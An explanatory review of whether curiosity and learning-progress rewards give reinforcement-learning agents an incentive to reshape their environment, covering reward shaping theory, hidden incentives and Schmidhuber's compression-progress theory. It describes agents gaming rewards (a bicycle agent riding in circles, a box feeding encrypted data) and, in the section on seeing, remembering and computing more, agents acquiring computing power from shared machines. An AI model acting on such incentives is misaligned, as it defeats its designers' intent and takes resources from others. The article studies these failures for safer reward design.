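# Do curiosity and learning-progress rewards give AI agents a reason to change their environment?

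## Rewards that an agent generates from its own learning

Intrinsic rewards are training signals that an artificial agent computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted the last event or how much its predictions have improved. With extrinsic rewards, the usual kind, a designer rewards the agent for success at a task. Computer scientists have built agents that learn from intrinsic rewards since 1990, mostly to make them explore unfamiliar surroundings.

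Suppose a robot is shut in a room and rewarded only for learning. Once it has learned how the door swings, how the ball rolls and what is in the drawers, it has nothing left to learn there, and its reward drops to zero. It could then go idle, leave for the next room if it can open the door, or stay and move the furniture so that the ball bounces in ways it can't yet predict. Does the reward give the robot a reason to move the furniture, and would a robot trained on that reward ever discover this?

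### From reward to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If a robot must push furniture for a hundred steps before anything new happens, the eventual reward counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0.9, it counts for less than a hundredth of one per cent, which is too little to make the robot push the furniture. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that when γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters.

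Many of these agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given state. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives there before acting. Most intrinsic rewards measure something about this model, such as its errors or improvement.

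Designers add intrinsic rewards because task rewards are often too rare to learn from. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) illustrates the problem with the standard example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches, and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. A designer can add smaller rewards along the way, but that takes expertise and often produces unexpected errors. Designers usually train the agent on a weighted sum of the task reward and an intrinsic one instead.

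The other, more ambitious motive is some researchers' wish for open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring skills with no final task in view. According to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), this requires the agent to keep gaining useful information about its environment. A fixed intrinsic reward doesn't guarantee this. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an agent can exhaust such a reward and then cycle through the same few behaviours indefinitely. He lists ways to keep the challenges growing, including evolving competitors and software that generates new environments. Both provide new challenges from outside the agent, whereas the furniture-moving robot would create its own by changing its environment.

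An intrinsic reward depends only on how pieces of information compare, such as what the agent expected against what it saw, or how well it did yesterday against today. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that a drive to find food is internal but not intrinsic, because it depends on what the signal means. When the agent learns, its expectations or performance change, so the same room can give a high reward on Monday and none on Friday, even though nobody has touched it.

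### The families of reward, and when each stops paying

The simplest version pays the agent for being wrong. Its world model *f* takes the current state *s* and action *a* and predicts the next state. The reward is the distance between that prediction and the state *s′* that actually follows:

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

Noise is a problem for this type of surprise reward. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) proved that the reward, averaged over possible outcomes, is the sum of what the observation reveals about how the environment works and the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew everything about the environment. Only the first part shrinks as the agent learns, so the agent can keep getting rewarded forever for watching television static.

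A learning-progress reward pays for becoming less wrong. The model makes its prediction, updates itself on what happened, then predicts the same event again. The reward is the drop in error:

r = ‖s′ − f_old(s, a)‖ − ‖s′ − f_new(s, a)‖

Under a learning-progress reward, static earns the agent nothing, because no update helps to predict it. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a world full of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds a source of white noise. The best policy is to open the next unopened red box. He describes such an agent as "continually motivated to create more surprising data", though in this example it creates data only by opening boxes and doesn't otherwise change its world.

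Testing the model twice on the *same* event matters because simply comparing recent errors with earlier ones can reward an agent merely for changing what it observes. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of a robot that watches a leaf in the wind, which it predicts badly, then turns to a white wall, which it predicts perfectly. Its errors drop sharply, so it receives a large reward despite having learned nothing. The designer can avoid this by using the before-and-after test above, or by grouping similar situations and tracking progress within each group.

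The table lists these two rewards with five others. Most of the definitions go back to Oudeyer and Kaplan. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) introduced surprise minimisation in its current form.

| Reward | What it pays for | What makes the pay dry up |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A wrong prediction | An accurate model of everything within reach; noise keeps it flowing |
| Novelty | Observations that are rare or unlike earlier ones | Repetition, once the agent has been everywhere it can go; noise can pass for novelty |
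| Learning progress | A fall in prediction error | Mastery, and also pure noise, where no progress is possible |
| Information gain | A shift in beliefs about which environment the agent is in | Certainty about how the environment works |
| Competence progress | A rising success rate at goals the agent sets itself | Goals it has mastered, and goals it can't get better at |
| Empowerment | Having many distinct outcomes that its actions could reliably bring about | Loss of control, through confinement, noise or interference; familiarity makes no difference |
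| Surprise minimisation | States that its model already finds likely | Disruption; familiarity raises the pay |

Rewards based on competence can differ from rewards based on knowledge. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a state the agent has visited many times is uninteresting by the standard of knowledge but still interesting by the standard of competence, as long as the agent is getting faster at reaching it. Our robot may know exactly what is in the drawer and still earn a reward for opening it more skilfully. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes systems that direct practice to the goals where performance has changed most, for better or worse, so a forgotten skill becomes worth practising again.

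The last two rewards in the table, empowerment and surprise minimisation, work quite differently from the rest. Belikov notes that empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, so a robot doesn't lose any of it by learning everything about its room. If such a robot moves furniture, it does so to gain options, even if there is nothing new to learn. A surprise-minimising robot, unlike a curious one, gets the most reward when nothing unexpected happens in its room. Berseth and colleagues describe its policy as seeking stable situations that counteract sources of disorder. All the rewards in the table might therefore give an agent a reason to alter its room, but they would favour different alterations.

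An agent may never change the rest of its environment if it can keep earning reward from a single object, which Belikov calls "camping on a toy". An empowerment agent may keep playing with a switch that has many settings, because the switch is easy to control and its effects are predictable. An agent rewarded for information gain can camp too, if the designer measures the gain on the current state of the world rather than on the world's rules. Each throw of a fair die then earns ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, however often the agent has thrown it. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can prevent this, and proposes environments where energy is too scarce for the agent to keep camping.

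### Where these rewards are in use

In 2025 and 2026 researchers used such rewards mostly to gather training experience and to decide what an agent should practise next. Keller and colleagues tried 24 intrinsic objectives in the same world-model agent. They let it explore without a task, then tested how well the resulting model supported tasks it had never trained on. Rewards from the curiosity family (prediction error, uncertainty, learning progress) did best overall. In simulated body control, many of the objectives did as well as training on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best objective reached 51 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the task. These scores measure what the agents learned, not the state in which they left the game world.

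Recent methods use language models as learners and as advisers. *MAGELLAN* (2025) trains a language-model agent to estimate its current and recent competence at each goal, and picks the goals where the estimate has changed most. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) chooses among 256 written goals in Craftax by combining measured learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks will help with others. In training for reasoning, *ExTra* (2026) gives a novelty bonus to lines of reasoning whose text differs from the others.

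*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, November 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, argues that a bonus for unusual text does not make a model curious. It identifies four recurring ingredients of curiosity in the reinforcement-learning literature: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model from current interaction, a reward for its improvement, and actions chosen with that reward in view. For language-model agents, it adds that the improvement must outlast the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. Current agents mostly fail to meet these conditions because their weights are fixed while they work. Raising the randomness of their output or giving them more documents changes how one samples the model, but not what it has learned about the world. A bonus for varied output has a more basic flaw, because it measures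 only the model's own text and not how the environment responds.

One objection is that a language model does improve its predictions as its context fills up. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but reply that the expected improvement doesn't influence what the agent does next, and that the improvement is lost with the context. Elmoznino and colleagues had already shown, in June 2026, one way to make expected improvement guide actions. They trained a separate policy to seek whatever most improves a frozen model's predictions. But their guarantee holds only where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, so it doesn't cover environments where the agent's actions have lasting effects.

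Ordinary agents can show little curiosity. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents. In over 90 per cent of attempts at AppWorld, a test with simulated apps, the agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 per cent.

Amayuelas and colleagues judge that a few systems meet the four requirements for a given domain. One is WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results come in, and acts where its predictions are poor. None fully meets the further requirement that the agent itself choose what to investigate, which the paper applies only to open-ended curiosity. This is the requirement relevant to the robot and its room, because the paper's design allows such an agent to devise its own environments as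 well as its own questions.

### What counts as changing the environment

Environment shaping is a lasting change that an agent makes to its surroundings, to other agents or to the tasks it meets. An agent has shaped its environment, rather than merely explored it, if a second agent with no memories would face a changed world after taking its place.

An agent has shaped its environment if a newcomer would find it changed after the agent has left. Moving the furniture passes this test, but walking next door or learning something does not, because the agent's knowledge leaves with it. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe a reader who finishes a novel and goes straight back to the bookshop for another. That reader has secured a steady supply of new material without shaping anything. Writing a novel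 for the shop to sell would be shaping, and so would teaching a companion a new game or setting the exercises that the next agent will have to solve. The test sets no minimum size, so a switch left in a different position passes, but the changes of interest here are those that alter what the newcomer could learn or control.

Arguments about curious agents often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent can collect more reward by shaping its environment than by leaving it alone, which can be checked by calculating the best total reward in each case. The second is that training leads the agent to shape its environment. This has to be tested by experiment, and the result depends on the algorithm, the discount factor and chance. The third is that the shaping does harm, which depends on who else uses the environment.

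An agent's policy has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the reward used in training, whether or not training ever finds that behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive present. It calls the incentive revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does so. In the paper's example game, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating slightly lowers its reward now but improves the next round. With the discount factor γ set to zero, the agent should ignore the next round and always defect, but some learning algorithms, including the standard Q-learning algorithm, sometimes cooperated. A designer therefore can't assume that setting a short horizon will stop an agent from changing its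 environment.

The same authors do not consider a learner's influence on its own future data bad in itself. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions changes the traffic it later observes, and this change is welcome. They also note that a behaviour can occur by accident when nothing rewards it. If a robot knocks over a chair on its way to the door, it has changed the room, but that is not evidence that its reward encouraged it to do so. To show that an intrinsic reward was responsible, one would have to train the same robot without that reward and check whether it still knocks over the chair.

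## Theory: when changing the world pays for a learner

One can work out on paper whether a learning reward gives an agent an incentive to change its environment. For learning-progress rewards, this depends largely on which data the designer uses to measure the agent's learning.

### Why a mastered room gives a reason to build

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines learning progress in a way that makes the calculation simple. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations, and a compressor, a program that exploits regularities, encodes that history in as few bits as it can. Compression and prediction go together, because an event that the agent's model expects takes few bits to record. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h, the reward for improving the compressor is the number of bits saved:

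r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

This is like the earlier before-and-after test, but it uses the agent's whole history instead of a single event, so the test data grow with every step.

A robot that has mastered its room gets r = 0 at every step, so leaving the room as it is has a total value of zero. Suppose a series of k actions would produce objects whose behaviour the robot can't yet predict but could learn. The first new reward would arrive after k steps, so its value at the start is γᵏ times its size, which is positive for any γ above zero. If the actions carry no penalty and there is nothing else to learn from, the best policy is to take them. The robot would still get no reward from building a machine that produced pure noise.

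According to Schmidhuber, a good learning algorithm steers the agent towards "finding or creating new, previously unknown but learnable regularities", and the formula treats finding and creating the same way.

To put numbers on this, suppose the robot can build a pattern generator, say a set of ramps and pegs that sends the ball along a new, learnable path each time. Building takes three steps and earns nothing. After that the generator yields 10 bits of learning progress a step for ever. At the moment the robot starts building, this is worth

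γ³ × 10 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, that is 0.729 × 100, or 72.9 bits. With γ at 0.5 it is 2.5 bits, and for an agent that counts only the next step it is zero.

A short-sighted robot with nothing else to do would still build, because even 2.5 bits is better than nothing. The horizon starts to matter when building carries a penalty or competes with another activity. Suppose the robot can learn 2 bits a step for ever by watching traffic through a window, but can't watch and build at the same time.

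| Discount factor γ | Value of building (bits) | Value of watching (bits) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.9 | 20 | Build |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | Watch |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | Watch |

The robot has a reason to change its environment only if γ is above about 0.58. Below that, it still has a reason to explore what is already there.

The generator probably won't supply new patterns for ever, because ramps and pegs follow rules, and once the robot has learned those it can predict every path. If learning the rules takes only five patterns, building one generator is worth 29.9 bits at a γ of 0.9. The robot could then take the generator apart and build a different one, and repeating this indefinitely is worth 52.4 bits. A generator that runs out of new patterns is worth less to build, but it gives the robot a reason to keep rebuilding its room.

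### The missing charge for new data

Suppose the generator's first pattern takes 12 bits to record when it appears, and 2 bits once the robot has learned it. The robot earns 10 bits. But the pattern also added 12 bits to the history when it arrived, and the robot paid nothing for that. Over a whole life, without discounting, the rewards add up to

total reward = bits needed at the start + bits added by new observations − bits needed at the end

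The middle term adds up the loss on each observation, measured when the observation arrived. In a room that the robot can't alter, the learnable part of this term eventually stops growing, but it can grow without limit if the robot can keep making new things.

A well-known failure from 1998 has the same structure. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it could keep undoing its progress without penalty and earn the reward again. A curious robot can do much the same by adding unfamiliar patterns to its history and then learning them.

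The designer could subtract from the robot's reward the bits that new observations add. Each pattern would then bring a loss of 2 bits instead of a gain of 10. But the total reward over a finite life would equal the bits needed to record the robot's history at the start minus the bits needed at the end. The robot would therefore do best by keeping its history as easy to record as possible, which it could do by sitting in the dark. Schmidhuber gives the observations of an agent that always stays in the dark as an example of boring data, so the subtraction would defeat the purpose of the reward.

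### Scoring progress on a fixed set

A less drastic remedy is to stop the test data from growing. The designer records a set of events in advance and rewards the robot only when its error on that set falls. Call the error E₀ at the start and E₁, E₂ and so on after each update. The rewards then add up to

(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_(N−1) − E_N) = E₀ − E_N

The sum telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate errors cancel. If the starting error is 40 bits, the robot can never earn more than 40 bits in total, whatever it builds. Once it has mastered the set, a pattern generator brings it no more reward at any discount factor. Discounting doesn't raise the cap, and neither does forgetting and relearning, because each lapse loses as much reward as the recovery gains. A designer who rewarded improvements but ignored lapses would repeat the bicycle mistake, because the robot could then keep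 collecting reward by forgetting and relearning.

Some intrinsic rewards have this cap built in. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note in *BAMDP Shaping* that information gain, measured as the fall in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, telescopes without discounting, so the total reward is the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. An agent that starts with 40 bits of uncertainty about the rules of its world can therefore gain at most 40 bits in total. This cap applies only to uncertainty about fixed rules, so it doesn't cover the endless die throws of the earlier example.

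Rewards for the *movement* of beliefs look similar but lack the cap. Suppose an agent's confidence in some hypothesis goes from 50 per cent to 80 and back to 50. Its uncertainty ends where it began, so the information gains cancel, but a reward for absolute movement counts 60 percentage points. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares four reward rules in an example where an agent can have complete information at once or less information in stages. Information gain and a rule based on the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, both favoured complete information. Two rules that reward belief movement favoured the partial information in stages, at every discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. An agent under those two rules can therefore gain more reward by using any power it has to ration its evidence.

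Once the robot has mastered the fixed set, it gets no reward for learning anything else, so researchers who want open-ended learning can't use the set for long.

### Potential-based shaping

When an agent also has a task, the designer wants the intrinsic reward to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, used the telescoping sum to find a form of extra reward that achieves this. The designer gives every state a score, its potential Φ, and rewards each step from state s to state s′ with

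F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen shows how this repairs a simplified bicycle problem. The agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal that gives a reward of 100. Every step gives −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can keep doing this for ever instead of finishing. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position, a step back gives −4 and the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

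The extra rewards cancel in the same way along any route. Over an endless run with discounting, they add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy receives this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from rescaling the task reward, no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment, though another form may be harmless in a particular one.

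*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the assumptions. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded. In a task that ends, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did, and designers usually set it to zero. The extra reward must not change the task reward or the laws of the environment. The potential may change during training, provided that each step subtracts the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and adds the new state's potential at the time the agent arrived. Under these assumptions, single steps around a loop can still earn a reward, but going round the loop can't raise the total.

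Rearranging furniture changes the state of the environment but not its laws, so the assumption about those laws still holds. If the task rewards the robot for clearing a path to the door, it will still clear the path. If the furniture is irrelevant to the task, the extra reward gives the robot no lasting reason to touch it. For a robot with no task, every policy earns the same total reward, so it has no reason to build, explore or do anything else. Potential-based shaping therefore lets curiosity safely aid a task but not serve as an agent's only purpose.

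### Potentials for agents that learn

What a robot has left to learn depends on everything it has seen, not only on where it is, so a potential defined over physical states can't express it. Lidayan and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's entire history as part of the state. In the resulting Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the agent starts with probabilities for the different environments it might be in and updates them as it observes more. An action changes both the world and what the agent knows. The designer can assign each history h a potential φ(h) and reward the agent with γφ(h_new) − φ(h_old).

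Their main theorem concerns meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts a learning algorithm so that it learns well across many environments. The theorem shows that extra reward based on a potential over histories never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of extra reward guarantees this. It assumes that the distribution of environments is known, that the extra reward goes to the outer process, and that this reward isn't among the agent's observations.

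The test was a gambling problem with two levers and ten pulls in all. One lever paid out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The extra signal was the number of times the learner pulled whichever lever had paid out first. When this signal was used as a potential, the outer process found good learners sooner and could still reach the best one. When it was used directly as a reward, the process produced learners that stuck to the first lever that paid out, even when that was the 10 per cent lever.

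Ordinary training adjusts a policy rather than a learning algorithm, and in this case the theorem also requires that the potential have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on it can't give any policy a noticeable advantage. In a world with 100 levers, the number of different levers tried so far meets both requirements, since it never falls and can't exceed 100. The number of different patterns seen so far has no upper limit if the robot can build a generator that keeps producing new ones, so it doesn't qualify. The proof also assumes episodes of equal length, or a correction for those that end early.

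Lidayan and colleagues also show that a safe potential doesn't always help. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gather enough speed to climb out. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. A potential based on the car's current distance neither harmed nor helped. With a potential based on its greatest distance so far, the car reached the goal sooner.

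For curiosity, the paper proposes one potential equal to the best accuracy the agent's world model has reached on a fixed set of events, and a second potential for unfamiliar states. In a small demonstration with eight states, this led the agent to the task reward, whereas a plain prediction-error reward had left it watching a noisy television. The demonstration kept the set of events fixed, but for longer training the paper suggests refreshing it every few batches, for instance with the recent events the model predicted worst.

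Refreshing the set could bring back the incentive to build. Some of the hard-to-predict events the robot makes today may enter tomorrow's set, and if the count restarts with each new set, more reward becomes available each time. Lidayan and colleagues require the set to stay fixed long enough for the potential to settle, which keeps the reward from changing which policy is best between refreshes. An agent that planned across several refreshes could still have a reason to build.

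Other researchers give the agent existing intrinsic rewards but subtract them later. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the theorem to rewards that depend on an agent's history, for tasks divided into episodes. One of its methods subtracts all of an episode's curiosity rewards at the last step, and another subtracts each reward after a set delay. Either way, the agent gains no lasting reward by manufacturing novelty. Lidayan and colleagues object to subtracting the rewards at the end of the episode, because what an agent has learned keeps its value after the episode ends.

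Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested these conversions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where task rewards are rare. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, they report that none of the converted rewards did better than an ordinary novelty bonus, because they slowed learning too much. Their own method, which corrects the bonus only when it would change which action looks best for the task, did beat the ordinary bonus. But it decides when to correct the bonus by estimating the long-term value of each action, so it is only as reliable as those estimates. If agents learn badly with the safe versions, a designer has a reason to keep the raw bonus, along with whatever incentive it creates.

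### Removing the conditions one at a time

The pattern generator's value of 72.9 bits depends on four conditions, and removing any one of them from the example reduces the value to zero.

| Condition | A way to remove it | Why building is then worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A long horizon | Count only the next step | The first reward comes too late to count |
| Power to alter the source of data | Bolt down the furniture | The robot can't build; it can only watch, leave or go idle |
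| A moving yardstick | Score progress on a fixed set that the robot has mastered | New patterns don't affect the score |
| A policy optimised across its own learning updates | Judge each policy with the world model frozen | A frozen model makes no progress |

The entry about bolted furniture is the most certain because it doesn't depend on how the agent learns, but the condition it describes is hard to arrange outside a laboratory. An agent that learns from a fixed recording can choose where to look but can't change what is there, whereas an agent that acts in a shared building or talks to people can usually change what it will observe later.

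The horizon the designer sets is less dependable. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma game, some learning algorithms acted to benefit the next round even though the designer had set the discount factor γ to zero.

Most ordinary algorithms only partly meet the condition about learning updates. Lidayan and colleagues explain why with the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10 per cent chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Each move between the two plants subtracts 5. With γ at 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is bare is worth about 600. Many common algorithms miss the better plan because they choose as if their beliefs will never change. They compare 420 for staying on the weed with 280 for moving to the bush and staying there even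 if it is bare, so they never check the bush.

A robot with this kind of algorithm wouldn't work out that a generator is worth building, because the algorithm ignores the learning a generator would make possible. The incentive to build would still exist, though, and the robot could discover it by accident. If it knocked some ramps together and received 10 bits, an ordinary algorithm would raise its estimate for those actions and repeat them, perhaps even after the reward had run out. Schmidhuber warns that curiosity rewards fall as an agent masters things, and that traditional algorithms aren't guaranteed to predict this fall, as a good algorithm must. The reward can also arrive long after the actions that earned it, which makes it hard to tell which actions to repeat.

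The derivation therefore shows that the reward favours building under all four conditions. Experiments are needed to determine how often agents would learn to build during training.

### Seeing, remembering and computing more

A robot may stop learning because its camera is poor or its memory is full, even though the room still holds plenty to learn. The position paper *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, February 2026) argues that curiosity then favours changing the agent's own limits. An agent can be curious only about what it can sense, model or act on. If one of these abilities limits its learning, the paper concludes, the agent should "prefer interventions that relax whichever bottleneck most improves future learning progress", as long as the cost is not too high.

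The paper's equations include everything the incentive needs. They treat the agent's capacities for sensing, acting and computing as quantities that its own actions can change. The reward is learning progress on the most recent observations, so the data used to measure progress keep changing. The objective sums this reward over time with discounting, subtracts costs for observation, action, computation and memory, and covers both the agent's learning updates and its choice of actions. The pattern generator's arithmetic therefore applies here too. If the agent spent three steps fitting a better camera that then yielded 10 bits a step, the camera would be worth 72.9 bits at a γ of 0.9, minus the costs, provided the new view kept offering something to learn.

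Csaky hypothesises that an agent able to invest in its own sensors, actions and communication will do so until the costs outweigh the gains, but doesn't prove this or report any experiments. A stronger version, in which the barrier between agent and environment almost disappears, is explicitly a conjecture about an idealised limit, not a prediction for real systems. Csaky says that an agent that never invests despite clear gains, or always invests too much whatever the cost, would count against the hypothesis. The paper proposes starting with grid worlds where the experimenter can blur the agent's sensors, delay its observations or restrict its actions, and then see what the agent spends its budget on.

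An agent clearly shapes its environment when it takes memory or computing time from a shared machine, because less is left for a newcomer. Upgrading a camera on its own body is at most a borderline case.

A fixed test set removes the reward for manufactured novelty, but it doesn't fully remove this incentive. Suppose the robot has 40 bits left to gain on a fixed set and learns 2 bits a step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its remaining reward is worth 17.6 bits. If it first spends three steps obtaining more computing power and then learns 10 bits a step, the same 40 bits are worth 25.1. The fixed set limits the robot's total reward, but a robot that discounts the future still gains by collecting that reward sooner. To remove this incentive too, the designer would have to penalize the extra computing power, as the cost terms in Csaky's objective do.

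## Thought experiments with idealised agents

A robot that builds a pattern generator earns a modest reward, but a better planner might find something that earns far more. Several researchers have tried to work out what that would be by imagining an agent that always finds the best policy, however much computation this takes.

### Science and art as compression

Schmidhuber argues that compression progress, which he offers as a reward to make robots explore, also accounts for science, art, music and jokes.

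Physics is his clearest case. Storing observations of falling apples one by one takes many bits. A short program containing Newton's law of gravity reproduces them closely, so the observer needs to store only the law and small deviations. General relativity explains many of those deviations, so it saves more bits. On this account, a physicist designs an experiment to produce data that some undiscovered law will compress.

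Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest in art. Something is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while that number is falling. A listener who has just heard a song ten times in a row can't encode it any more briefly, and a song with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm may sound like noise. The most rewarding song is somewhere between these extremes and differs between listeners. Artists get the reward for improved encoding by making such works, and audiences by taking them in. Schmidhuber describes his own pleasure at finding, after hundreds of failed attempts, simple geometric rules for constructing a drawing. He says scientists can write down the regularity they have found, whereas someone enjoying a painting may be unable to say what they have grasped.

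The theory assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future. Schmidhuber explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### The encrypted box

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, again citing science and art as examples of what it would motivate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, objected from the audience that the agent would score higher by building a device to feed it encrypted data than by pursuing science or art. The device would generate a random cryptographic key, use it to encrypt a very regular stream of data, show the agent the encrypted stream and then reveal the key.

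Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros under a 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like a million coin flips, so the agent has to store a million bits. With the key, the agent can replace them with the instruction "encrypt a million zeros with this key", which takes 256 bits plus a program for the cipher. The agent stores that program only once, so each new key saves about 999,744 bits, and the device can keep producing new keys for as long as it runs. The pattern generator's ramps and pegs stop producing reward once the robot has learned their rules. New keys can keep producing reward because knowing how the cipher works doesn't help the agent guess them.

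No laboratory could give an agent much more reward than the box does. Over its life, an agent can't save more bits than its sensors deliver, and the box turns more than 99.9 per cent of those bits into reward. Natural scenes yield less reward, because the agent can predict much of what it sees straight away, and some of the rest is noise that it can never compress.

Discounting changes the design of the box, but the box remains attractive. If the sensors deliver 10,000 bits a step, a million bits take 100 steps to arrive. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward for the key is worth only about 27 bits at the start. A smaller box that reveals a key at every step saves 9,744 bits each time, for a discounted total of about 97,000 bits.

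Yudkowsky accepts that science and art produce the reward. His objection holds if even one duller activity produces more of it, because an agent that maximises the reward would choose that activity instead.

### Does a revealed key count as learning?

Whether the box gives the agent reward depends on what the agent can compute. Looks (2010) discusses a similar objection in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. The objection uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long stream that looks random. The agent stores 2ⁿ bits of the generator's output, then looks up the n-bit seed. It then needs only the seed and the generator's code to reproduce the output.

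Looks points out that the seed may be worthless to an agent that ignores running time. Such an agent can store the beginning of the stream with a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces that beginning. The program would take extremely long to run, but it is short, so the agent has a compact encoding before it sees the seed. Schmidhuber's theory also allows encodings to be measured by the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Under that measure, Looks finds that the seed saves only about log n bits, because just writing out 2ⁿ bits takes a very long time.

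The same reasoning applies to the million encrypted zeros. The table leaves out the length of the cipher and search programs, and assumes that testing one key takes 256 steps.

| How the agent counts cost | Before the key (bits) | After the key (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length only | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Program length plus log of running time | 520 | 276 | 244 |
| Program length, if the program can finish in practice | 1,000,000 | 256 | 999,744 |

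Of the 520 bits, 256 are for a stored stretch of the stream and 264 are for the time needed to test 2²⁵⁶ keys. So an agent with unlimited computing time has no use for the box, while an agent with realistic limits gets almost the full million bits. Looks acknowledges that this is a problem for the theory, because Schmidhuber intends it for agents too limited to try every seed.

An agent can also be too limited to gain reward from the key. A neural network that learns by small adjustments to predict its next observation would have little chance of working out a modern cipher, even if it could see the key. It would treat both the stream and the key as random noise. Schmidhuber similarly notes that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can compute them. But whoever builds the box can choose an easier puzzle, one that produces data this particular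 learner can predict only after a hint.

The word "compressor" is also ambiguous. In his appendix, Schmidhuber measures a compressor by the length of the program that reproduces the agent's history, so each new key shortens that program and earns a reward. One could instead treat the compressor as a general method, like the software that makes zip files. After a few boxes, a good method would have learned to look for a key and try it on the preceding stream. It would then shorten the next stream without changing, so the old and new versions would perform equally well and the reward would be zero. Under this definition, compression progress rewards the agent only until it has learned how such boxes work.

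Unlike an ordinary discovery, such as a program for π that can predict digits its finder has never seen, yesterday's key also doesn't help predict tomorrow's stream. The box therefore breaks the assumption that explaining past data helps predict future data. Rewarding only better predictions of future data wouldn't solve the problem, because the box could reveal each key halfway through its stream and make the remaining half a million bits predictable.

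### Proposed repairs and the theory in 2026

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that an agent is rewarded for progress on books or faces but not on a pseudorandom stream. With the right weights, the agent would get no reward from the box. But someone has to choose the weights, and the reward would no longer depend only on the agent's own learning.

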